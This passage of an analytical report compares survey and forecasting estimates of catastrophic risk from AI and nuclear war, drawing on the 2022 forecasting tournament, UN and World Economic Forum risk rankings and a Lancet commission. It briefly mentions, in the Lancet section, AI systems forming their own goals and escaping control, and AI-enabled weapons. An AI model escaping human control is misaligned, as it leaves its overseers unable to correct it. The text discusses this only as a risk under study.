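| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
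| Any cause | | | 19% |

On these medians, nuclear war is three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but AI is five times as likely to kill everyone. The AI figures for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, so respondents apparently expected an AI disaster that large to leave no survivors. For nuclear war, extinction is only a tenth as likely as a billion deaths.

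Some of the answers look dated. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Jehn and colleagues' map of the labelled literature, drawn 17 years later, has no separate cluster for nanotechnology. The questionnaire did not list climate change, although several respondents wrote in disasters caused by it.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution, and their short report doesn't give the number of respondents or their fields. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Someone who thought superintelligent AI was impossible might have skipped the questions about it, but hardly anyone could have thought nuclear war impossible. Leaving out the blanks may therefore have raised the AI medians more than the nuclear ones. They also mentioned unpacking bias,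 the tendency to give an event a higher total probability after seeing its possible causes listed one by one.

The poll still had a long influence. Aird (2020) compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk and opened the post introducing it, *Database of existential risk estimates*, by betting that most readers had already seen figures from the 2008 poll. The post also quotes the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who thought the poll's estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable".

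A few authors in the database rated several hazards. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. In 2015 Pamlin and Armstrong estimated 0 to 10% for AI and 0.005% for nuclear war, counting only extinction or a collapse without recovery. Ord and Pamlin and Armstrong all rate AI as a greater existential danger than nuclear war, except near the bottom of Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI. But Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people who made them knew one another or had seen one another's numbers.

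### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute made a far more thorough attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general.

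The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then worked in teams, where they could read what others had written, argue about it and revise their forecasts. Each team also summarized its members' main arguments.

The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody will know the answers for 2100 for decades. For questions that ran past 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, according to Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest earned the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons. This scoring method rewards people for understanding the debate, but a participant can also score well by knowing a group's opinions when the group is wrong.

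The organisers counted the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, and any outcome with fewer than 5,000 people left as extinction. Their funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament, and participants never debated those questions.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The superforecasters' and AI experts' figures are from Hadshar. The nuclear experts' figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the experts' totals are from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

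| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts on that hazard | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts on that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | | 0.0018% | |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | | 0.0043% | |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

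### When AI comes first and when nuclear war does

The superforecasters' figures are the best for comparing hazards because the same 88 people answered the questions on AI and on nuclear weapons. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The ranking also reversed in the 2008 poll, which used different thresholds and surveyed different people.

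AI ranks highest on both measures in the experts' columns. But 30 AI experts supplied the catastrophe figure for AI and 13 nuclear experts supplied the one for nuclear weapons, so the gap could reflect differences between the two groups as much as differences between the hazards.

The order also changes with the date. These are the superforecasters' medians for all three years that the organisers asked about:

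| By the end of | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, and they even thought nuclear extinction by then was more likely than AI extinction. They put AI extinction ahead only from 2050. The experts' estimates shifted in the same direction. For 2030, AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe, and nuclear experts gave a 1% chance of a nuclear one. For 2050, the AI experts' estimate was the higher of the two, at 5% against 3.4%.

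Survey participants give nuclear war a higher probability than AI catastrophe when the threshold is low and the date is near, but a lower one for the most extreme outcome over a long period. The date matters because nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, whereas in 2022 many participants doubted that anyone would build a sufficiently advanced AI system in time.

The threshold matters because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, but thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Participants in the tournament pointed out that most targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on isolated islands or in the Arctic tundra. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that they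 expected roughly one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes.

Sceptics made the same point about AI, arguing that a machine would gain little from the effort of hunting down people in remote places. Others replied that, without setting out to kill anyone, an AI system might use up resources people need to survive or make the environment uninhabitable, in which case living somewhere remote would offer little protection.

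Medians also hide how differently individuals answered. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the lowest forecasts above zero were higher for nuclear extinction than for AI extinction. The most optimistic participants therefore ranked nuclear extinction as more likely than AI extinction, the reverse of the median ranking, and some of them must have considered extinction by AI almost impossible.

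### Where the nuclear numbers came from

Forecasters usually start from how often an event has happened before. No nuclear event has met the organisers' definition of a catastrophe, which required the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer. Participants disagreed about what starting point to use instead, and one team reported that the choice could change the estimate tenfold or more.

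Some used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for events that have not yet happened:

highest plausible yearly probability ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without the event

After 77 years, this gives about 3.9% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe by 2100 would be more than 95% likely. The rule therefore excludes only extremely high estimates, and it cannot explain why the median superforecaster chose 4% for the whole period instead of 1% or 20%.

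Participants used their judgement to fill the gap. Some listed the false alarms and crises of the Cold War and guessed how likely each had been to end in war, although nobody knows how many such incidents remain secret. Forecasts also depended on participants' views about nuclear winter. Some thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had let their politics influence their models, though they admitted that the researchers might have started campaigning because their results frightened them.

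AI forecasters had no comparable record of use or near misses. They argued about whether anyone would build a sufficiently advanced system this century and, if so, how it could kill so many people. Experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI catastrophe than on nuclear catastrophe. The AI experts' probability was nearly six times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' was twice the superforecasters'. For extinction, the ratios were almost equal, at 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear weapons. The institute reported the extinction gap in percentage points, which makes it look much larger for AI, mainly because both AI figures are higher.

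### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and their movement takes existential risk, especially from AI, very seriously. Someone who already fears an AI catastrophe has more reason to spend months discussing one, so the AI experts' 12% may be well above what AI researchers in general would say.

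Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity could end this century. The organisers had no personality tests to check this, but they warned that the experts who signed up might not represent their fields.

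Recruitment from effective altruism doesn't fully explain the experts' estimates. The nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, while Ord, whose book is well known in that movement, put the existential risk at 0.1%. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so if the experts had simply absorbed the movement's usual opinions, their figure should have been no higher than Ord's.

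Specialists might also give higher probabilities than other people do for the hazard they know best, either because they understand dangers that others miss or because people worried about a hazard choose to study it. The nuclear questions offer a partial test, since the Forecasting Research Institute published every group's answers.

| Group | People | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
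|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts on other subjects | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| General existential risk experts | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| College graduates | 478 | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear experts gave the same probability of catastrophe as experts on other subjects, though their figures for 2030 and 2050 were slightly lower. Their probability of extinction was nearly three times as high, but people who study existential risk in general gave an even higher one. There were only 13 nuclear experts, so one or two different recruits could have changed the median. On this evidence, the experts differed from the superforecasters more because of the kind of people who joined each group than because the experts specialised in a particular hazard.

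Participants who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so each estimate partly reflects how readily a person expects disasters in general. This matters less when the same people rate both hazards, because general pessimism should raise both numbers, but it can badly distort a comparison between a worried group of AI experts and a calmer group of nuclear experts.

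### Months of argument and the wording of the question

The organisers paid participants to persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. This suggests that new facts or arguments can't easily settle the dispute over AI.

The tournament's format may have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Another wanted calls in which people could properly question each other's assumptions. Fewer questions and more conversation might have changed more minds, so the result is weaker evidence about the arguments than it first appears.

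Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates for every hazard. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3% and extinction at 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% for AI experts as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they predicted other superforecasters' answers well, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. High scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the group rather than better judgement about 2100.

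The wording of the question had a much larger effect, at least on the public. In a separate survey, the institute asked some people for percentages and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in the first group and 1 in 15 million in the second, about a million times lower.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that percentages draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected that the examples shown with each question mattered more than the format, and wanted the experiment repeated with different examples. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts usually had settled views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. The first reader replied that even a thousandfold effect would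 be enormous.

If asking for odds lowered every hazard's figure by the same factor, the ranking of AI and nuclear war would stay the same, but the two figures might not fall equally. AI's lead over nuclear weapons in the tournament depends on the superforecasters' extinction figures, which were all well below 1%. People have little practice telling such small numbers apart. The superforecasters' catastrophe figures, which put nuclear weapons first, are somewhat less exposed to this problem.

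### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts for those questions with what happened. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

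| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are now four years old, which is a serious weakness in the ones about AI. Many participants were sceptical about an AI catastrophe partly because they thought advanced AI was far away.

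In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy just as profoundly. Under that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, up from the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction caused by AI in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The later question did not specify AI as the cause, so part of the increase may come from other hazards.

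The organisers did not ask the same question about catastrophe. If the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would go from about 2% to more than 9%, compared with their 4% for nuclear weapons, and AI would lead on both measures. Nuclear war's lead in the tournament therefore depends heavily on forecasts of AI progress that have already turned out too low.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right about the danger. They tended to expect rapid change, which helped their forecasts on AI but made them overestimate progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. The experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. It removed 0.01 million.

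Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute also found almost no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so a participant's accuracy on the questions for 2024 and 2025 gives little reason to trust or doubt their estimate of the probability of extinction.

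### Later studies of one hazard

The institute has since studied individual hazards in more depth. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and members of the public to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public. The experts divided the risk fairly evenly among five possible conflicts, assigning slightly more to one between Russia and NATO. They also thought that six policies, including a secure crisis hotline among nuclear-armed states, could together halve the risk.

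This sample of nuclear experts was more than eight times as large as the tournament's, and the typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The superforecasters' figure is still hard to reconcile with the earlier one. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, they gave a 1% chance of a death toll about 80 times smaller. Any war that killed 800 million people would also kill 10 million, so the smaller toll must be at least as likely over the same period. The 2022 question's deadline was five years later, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The two studies used different samples, and different people can easily disagree by this much. For the same reason, comparing a nuclear figure from one study with an AI figure from another is unreliable when they differ only by a factor of two or three.

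Older nuclear surveys vary even more, partly because they asked different questions. In a 1997 survey listed by Williams and colleagues, eleven nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. Seventy-nine specialists in proliferation and national security surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred in that period, an outcome that had an 80% chance if the estimate was correct.

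In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to study why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general.

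In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for what might bring the sides closer. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions about nearer-term events whose outcomes would change people's views of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has also assembled panels to forecast AI progress and the risk that language models will help people make biological weapons. This work can improve forecasts about AI, but it doesn't produce comparable forecasts about nuclear war.

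### Why surveys about AI alone cannot rank it

The June 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues covers only AI. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The 272 AI experts rated how severe the harm from different kinds of AI risk would be over the next five years, on the five-point scale that runs up to "catastrophic". Their answers can be used to compare one AI risk with another, such as weapons with loss of control, but not to rank AI against nuclear war, natural pandemics or asteroids, which they did not rate on the same scale. Surveys of people who publish AI research have the same limit, however many of them reply.

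A high estimate of AI risk from such a panel might reflect a particular fear of AI or a general expectation of disaster. The tournament's participants often had both, and researchers can tell them apart only by also asking about other hazards. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might put the chance of nuclear war at 1% or at 15%.

Taking the missing figure from the tournament would make the comparison worse, because Saeri and colleagues used a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the tournament did. AI would seem more dangerous than nuclear war partly because a much smaller disaster would count as an AI catastrophe. In the 2008 poll, the estimated chance of a catastrophic nuclear war tripled from 10% to 30% when the threshold fell from a billion deaths to a million.

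## Surveys that rank risks or ask what deserves more effort

In the best-known surveys of global risks, officials, executives, academics and campaigners rate a long list of dangers, which the organisers then rank by average rating. The organisers do not ask for probabilities, so the rankings are a poor guide to how likely any of these dangers is, though they are a fair guide to what influential people are worried about.

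### What a ranking leaves out

If a respondent gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance and nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, we know which they think is more likely and by how much. A ranking that puts war fourth and AI twelfth gives only the order, and each risk's place depends on what else is on the list. If the organisers split "war" into three items, AI could drop two places without anyone changing their mind about it.

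These surveys usually set a low threshold for harm, or none. In its first Global Risk Report, the United Nations (2024) asked people when each risk would have "a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity". For false information, 84% said this was already happening, and 77% said the same of rising inequality. People who define a global catastrophe by millions of deaths would not say that misinformation had already caused one.

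Rating scales also understate how much worse the worst events are than merely bad ones. Suppose, with invented scores, that people rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 7 and the organisers multiply the two. Pollution might get 7 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which makes 28, while a nuclear war that killed billions might get 2 and 7, which makes 14. The war could kill vastly more people, but its severity score is less than twice that of pollution because the scale stops at 7. This method therefore favours familiar problems that are already under way over rare disasters.

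### War rises and pandemics fall in the UN survey

The UN has run its survey twice. In 2024, more than 1,100 people in 136 countries rated 28 risks, which the organisers had chosen from over 100 in earlier risk reports. The second report, released on 15 September 2026, drew on about 1,300 responses collected between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The respondents came from 155 countries and worked in government, business, universities, civil society and international organisations.

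The main ranking orders risks by "importance", which combines likelihood with severity. The 2024 figures below come from the UN, and most of the 2026 positions come from *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), an article about the new report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

| Risk | Score, 2024 | Rank, 2024 | Rank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 1 | 1 |
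| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Biological risks | 32.3 | 11 | 19 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12 | 20 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 16 | |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 31.0 | 17 | 12 |

In 2024, AI and weapons of mass destruction were practically tied, with AI one place and a tenth of a point behind. Concern about both has grown since. Weapons of mass destruction entered the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, and AI entered it in Europe and North America.

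AI's rise from 17th to 12th place could have come from a small change of opinion. The eleven risks ranked 10th to 20th in 2024 were within 2.2 points of one another, on a list that ran from 23.4 to 37.2. If every other score had stayed the same, AI would have needed only a little over one extra point to rise five places. Biological risks and pandemics also fell from above AI to below it, which alone would have moved AI up two places. Still, the United Nations says that concern about AI and other new technologies has increased sharply, including the fear that they will concentrate power in few hands.

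Biological risks and pandemics lost more importance than anything else on the list. The UN attributes this to attention moving on in the six years since COVID-19. This seems right, because it is hard to think of anything that would have made a new pandemic so much less dangerous within two years. Biosecurity researchers likewise published most in the years after an outbreak. According to allAfrica (2026), the report similarly warns that the environmental risks that slipped down the list are less visible rather than less dangerous.

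### How soon, and how ready

The headlines in September were about war, which had climbed 16 places since 2024 to fifth in a separate ranking of how soon respondents expect each risk to do serious harm. Some 36% expected a large-scale war to do such harm within a year, and 76% within seven years. This ranking is easy to confuse with the ranking by importance. The article on allAfrica begins by putting war at the top of the experts' fears, but says further down that they rated inaction on climate change the most important risk.

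Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that biological risks also fell eight places in the ranking of how near each risk is. In the first survey, in 2024, 42% of respondents expected serious harm from AI and other frontier technologies to begin between 2025 and 2031, the largest share for any risk in that period. The share was 41% for pandemics and 34% for war.

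The UN also asks how well international institutions could deal with each risk. In the 2026 ranking, where 1st means best prepared, AI and frontier technologies came 24th of 28. Technology-driven concentration of power was 22nd, a breakdown of cybersecurity 26th and a geoengineering disaster 27th. AI was already 21st in 2024, so most of this pessimism is not new.

The scores behind the 2024 ranking are more informative than the risks' positions in it, because the UN published separate scores for spotting a risk, reducing it and limiting the damage.

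| Risk | Spotting it | Reducing it | Limiting the damage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

The overall scores for AI and weapons of mass destruction are again a tenth of a point apart, but the reasons behind them differ. Respondents thought institutions were bad at anticipating dangers from AI. They thought institutions understood the danger from weapons of mass destruction well enough but would be of little help once somebody used them. More research might improve institutions' ability to anticipate dangers from AI, while their ability to help after an attack probably depends more on what governments are willing to do.

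These ratings are opinions about institutions and do not measure how much work anyone is doing. A respondent can rate the world unprepared for AI because few people work on its risks, or because many do but the technology is advancing faster than their work.

### Thirtieth, eighth and fifth

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, has run a similar survey for two decades. For the latest one, it received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and used 1,302, according to the method appendix to its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). From a list of 33 risks, respondents first picked the one most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They then rated the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the forum ranked the averages.

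| Risk | Picked as likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30 | 5 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28 | 20 |
| Armed conflict between states | 14% | 5 | 12 |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27 | 22 |
| Extreme weather | 8% | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2 | 4 |

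AI rises further than any other risk between the two-year list and the ten-year list. A journalist could therefore cite the two-year list to write that leaders hardly worry about AI, or the ten-year list to write that it is one of their greatest fears.

The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons why AI ranked low over the two-year horizon. Respondents may think the harm is still some way off, or they may have counted it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The first reason doesn't fit well with AI's eighth place in the question about 2026, which is even nearer.

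The mismatch more likely comes from how the two results were calculated. When each person picks one risk, a small group with a strong opinion can move its choice well up the ranking, and 4% of 1,302 people is only about 50. An average counts every respondent, including the many who expected little harm from AI by 2028. The two results are compatible if a minority is very worried about AI in the near term and most people are not. The forum did not publish the spread of answers in its main findings, so this remains a guess.

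The forum also asked about people's general outlook and offered five answers. For the next two years, 8% of respondents chose the darkest, "Stormy: Global catastrophic risks looming", and 19% chose it for the next ten. When the forum asked about each type of risk separately, close to three-quarters chose one of the two darkest answers for the environment over ten years. Technology had the most optimists, with 18% expecting a calm or stable decade. AI's fifth place therefore does not mean that these respondents see technology as the likeliest source of a catastrophe. Many of them may be thinking of lost jobs, which the report discusses as one of AI's main long-term effects.

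### Nuclear war has no line of its own

Neither organisation lists nuclear war as a separate risk. The UN lists "large-scale war" and "weapons of mass destruction", while the forum lists armed conflict between states and a single item for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards. A respondent who fears a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO could express that fear under either heading, and a high score for war may come from people thinking of conventional fighting and disrupted trade. The forum's weapons item also covers accidents and pathogens.

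So anyone comparing AI with nuclear war has to choose another item to stand in for nuclear war. In the UN's 2026 list, war ranks eight places above AI. In the forum's two-year list, armed conflict ranks 25 places above AI and the weapons item two places above it. In the ten-year list, AI ranks seven places above armed conflict and 15 above the weapons item.

With either of the forum's stand-ins, AI ranks lower in the short run and higher in the long run. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also put nuclear weapons first for the near future and AI first for extinction by the end of the century. But the forum's respondents changed their order within ten years, and on a scale that stops well short of extinction. They may find it easier to imagine a war next year than in 2036. They also expected trade wars and sanctions to ease, ranking them first over two years and 19th over ten.

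### Does it matter who answers?

Rankings differ by region. In 2024, respondents to the UN survey placed AI among the top ten risks only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia. Only respondents in North Africa and Western Asia put weapons of mass destruction in their top ten. Two years later, Europeans and North Americans also placed AI in their top ten. Most of the labelled literature on AI catastrophe comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, so in 2024 officials and executives in some other regions ranked AI higher than those in the region that published most about it.

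Respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical and nuclear weapons tenth in the forum's ten-year list of risks, ten places higher than the whole sample did.

The differences between professions that the forum reports are smaller. Academics ranked armed conflict tenth over ten years, compared with twelfth in the whole sample. Government respondents ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies tenth, compared with eleventh. However, all the respondents belong to one organisation's network, and the academics among them may have more in common with the network's executives than with other academics. The forum also polls more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, but it asks them about threats to their own country, so their answers are weak evidence about dangers to the whole world.

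Both surveys include few specialists, or at least their answers can't be distinguished in the results. An epidemiologist and a banker each rate pandemics, AI and asset bubbles, and their answers count equally. One advantage over separate expert panels is that the same people rate every hazard, but most of the ratings come from people with no special knowledge of the hazard in question.

### Health experts put AI beside nuclear war

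A commission that starts from the worst case can reach a very different result. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of several dozen experts convened by the medical journal, named 17 threats to human health over the rest of the century. It said two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. An editorial in the journal called the likelihood of both low.

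The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It included only threats that people have some means of reducing, and each of the other 15 could cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*. Those 15 include climate change, natural pandemics and conventional war, as well as smoking, obesity, high blood pressure and cuts to foreign aid. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government covered only six hazards: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes.

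A billion DALYs is less than it sounds. If each death means the loss of 40 years of healthy life, a round figure chosen for illustration, a billion DALYs equals 25 million deaths over 75 years. The commission estimated that holding warming to about 1.8 °C instead of 4.4 °C would avert 1.89 billion DALYs, or roughly 47 million deaths on the same assumption.

To put extinction on this scale, one has to multiply by a probability:

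expected DALYs = probability × deaths × healthy years lost per death

If all eight billion people alive today died, losing 40 years each, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. A chance of about 1 in 320, or 0.3%, is therefore enough to bring the expected loss to one billion. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%, just above that threshold, and of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, below it. Nuclear war passes the threshold only if wars that leave survivors are included. The same group gave a 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, which makes the expected loss nearly 1.3 billion DALYs.

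The commission did not make this calculation. The result depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well, since halving the figure for AI extinction would drop that outcome below a threshold that smoking and obesity pass. The source of the commission's own judgement therefore matters too. If its members took the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from the 2022 tournament or similar surveys, they were repeating an existing opinion, and readers should not count the commission and the tournament as two separate findings.

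The commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. There is no comparable list for AI, and the commission instead described possible routes to disaster: biological weapons designed with AI, autonomous nuclear weapons, ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks, and loss of control over systems that form their own goals.

The last of these doesn't fit "malicious use" well, since a system can escape control without anyone intending harm. The category also overlaps with other hazards. The commission's pandemic category covers natural outbreaks, while press accounts such as *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) give AI-enabled biological weapons as the main example of the AI threat. The commission's nuclear category includes the launch of nuclear weapons by an AI system. A reader who counts engineered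 diseases as biological risks could accept all the commission's findings and still put pandemics, not AI, in the top tier.

AI ranked in the middle of the UN's list and at the top of this one, probably more because the criterion differed than because the people applying it came from a different profession. The commission asked which threats could end humanity, and few of the UN's 28 risks could. The commission's co-chair, Christopher Murray, said the members began with conflict, climate change and pandemics and widened the list later, so they do not appear to have set out to study AI.

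### Asking whether to do more

All these surveys are about danger or readiness, which doesn't show whether people think a risk gets too little attention. The UN did ask about that in general terms, and in 2026, 86% of its respondents said that funding for reducing risks was inadequate. According to allAfrica, the report singled out natural hazards and the possible collapse of international institutions as especially short of money. People who study human extinction don't usually put either risk first.

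The 86% figure is weak evidence about priorities, because respondents did not have to say what they would cut, or whether an extra million dollars should go to flood defences or to AI safety. Someone who thinks every risk deserves more money could have given the same answer.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from surveys of people who publish AI research. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked authors at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it does now, with answers ranging from "much less" to "much more". In 2016, about half of respondents chose "more" or "much more". The share was about 70% in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 authors took part in the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

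Only about 15% of the authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 responded. People who already worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, although the organisers offered payment, which should have attracted some who do not. Self-selection could explain a few percentage points or more, but it is a weaker explanation for the rise since 2016 unless it has become much stronger since then.

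A larger difficulty is that the question defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Its examples ranged from making models easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. A researcher who wanted more work on reliable medical software could therefore answer "much more" without considering catastrophe. The result is good evidence that AI researchers wanted more safety work in this broad sense, but only indirect evidence that they wanted more work on catastrophic risks.

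The answer "more than now" also depends on when the survey was taken. AI safety papers and grants have both grown quickly in recent years. Some respondents who asked for more in 2023 may think they have since got it, while others may think AI systems have advanced faster than the research and would give the same answer with more conviction.

Respondents also did not have to weigh AI against any other hazard. To rank hazards by how much extra effort they deserve, a survey would need to give the same people a fixed sum to divide among AI, nuclear war, pandemics and the rest, and tell them how much each already receives.

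## Whether little attention means neglect

People who count papers and grants usually want to argue that some risk deserves more effort than it gets. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Effort should go where a further unit of it reduces risk the most.
2. This tends to be where people make little effort relative to the size of the risk.
3. Counts of papers, staff and money measure the effort.
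4. Experts' probabilities measure the risk.
5. So the risk that gets the least attention per unit of probability deserves more.

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives, and it is treated as a reason to think that more effort would do more good. Governments take a great interest in nuclear security but philanthropists take little, so 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* argues that donors can probably find neglected ways to reduce the risk.

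### Where extra effort does the most good

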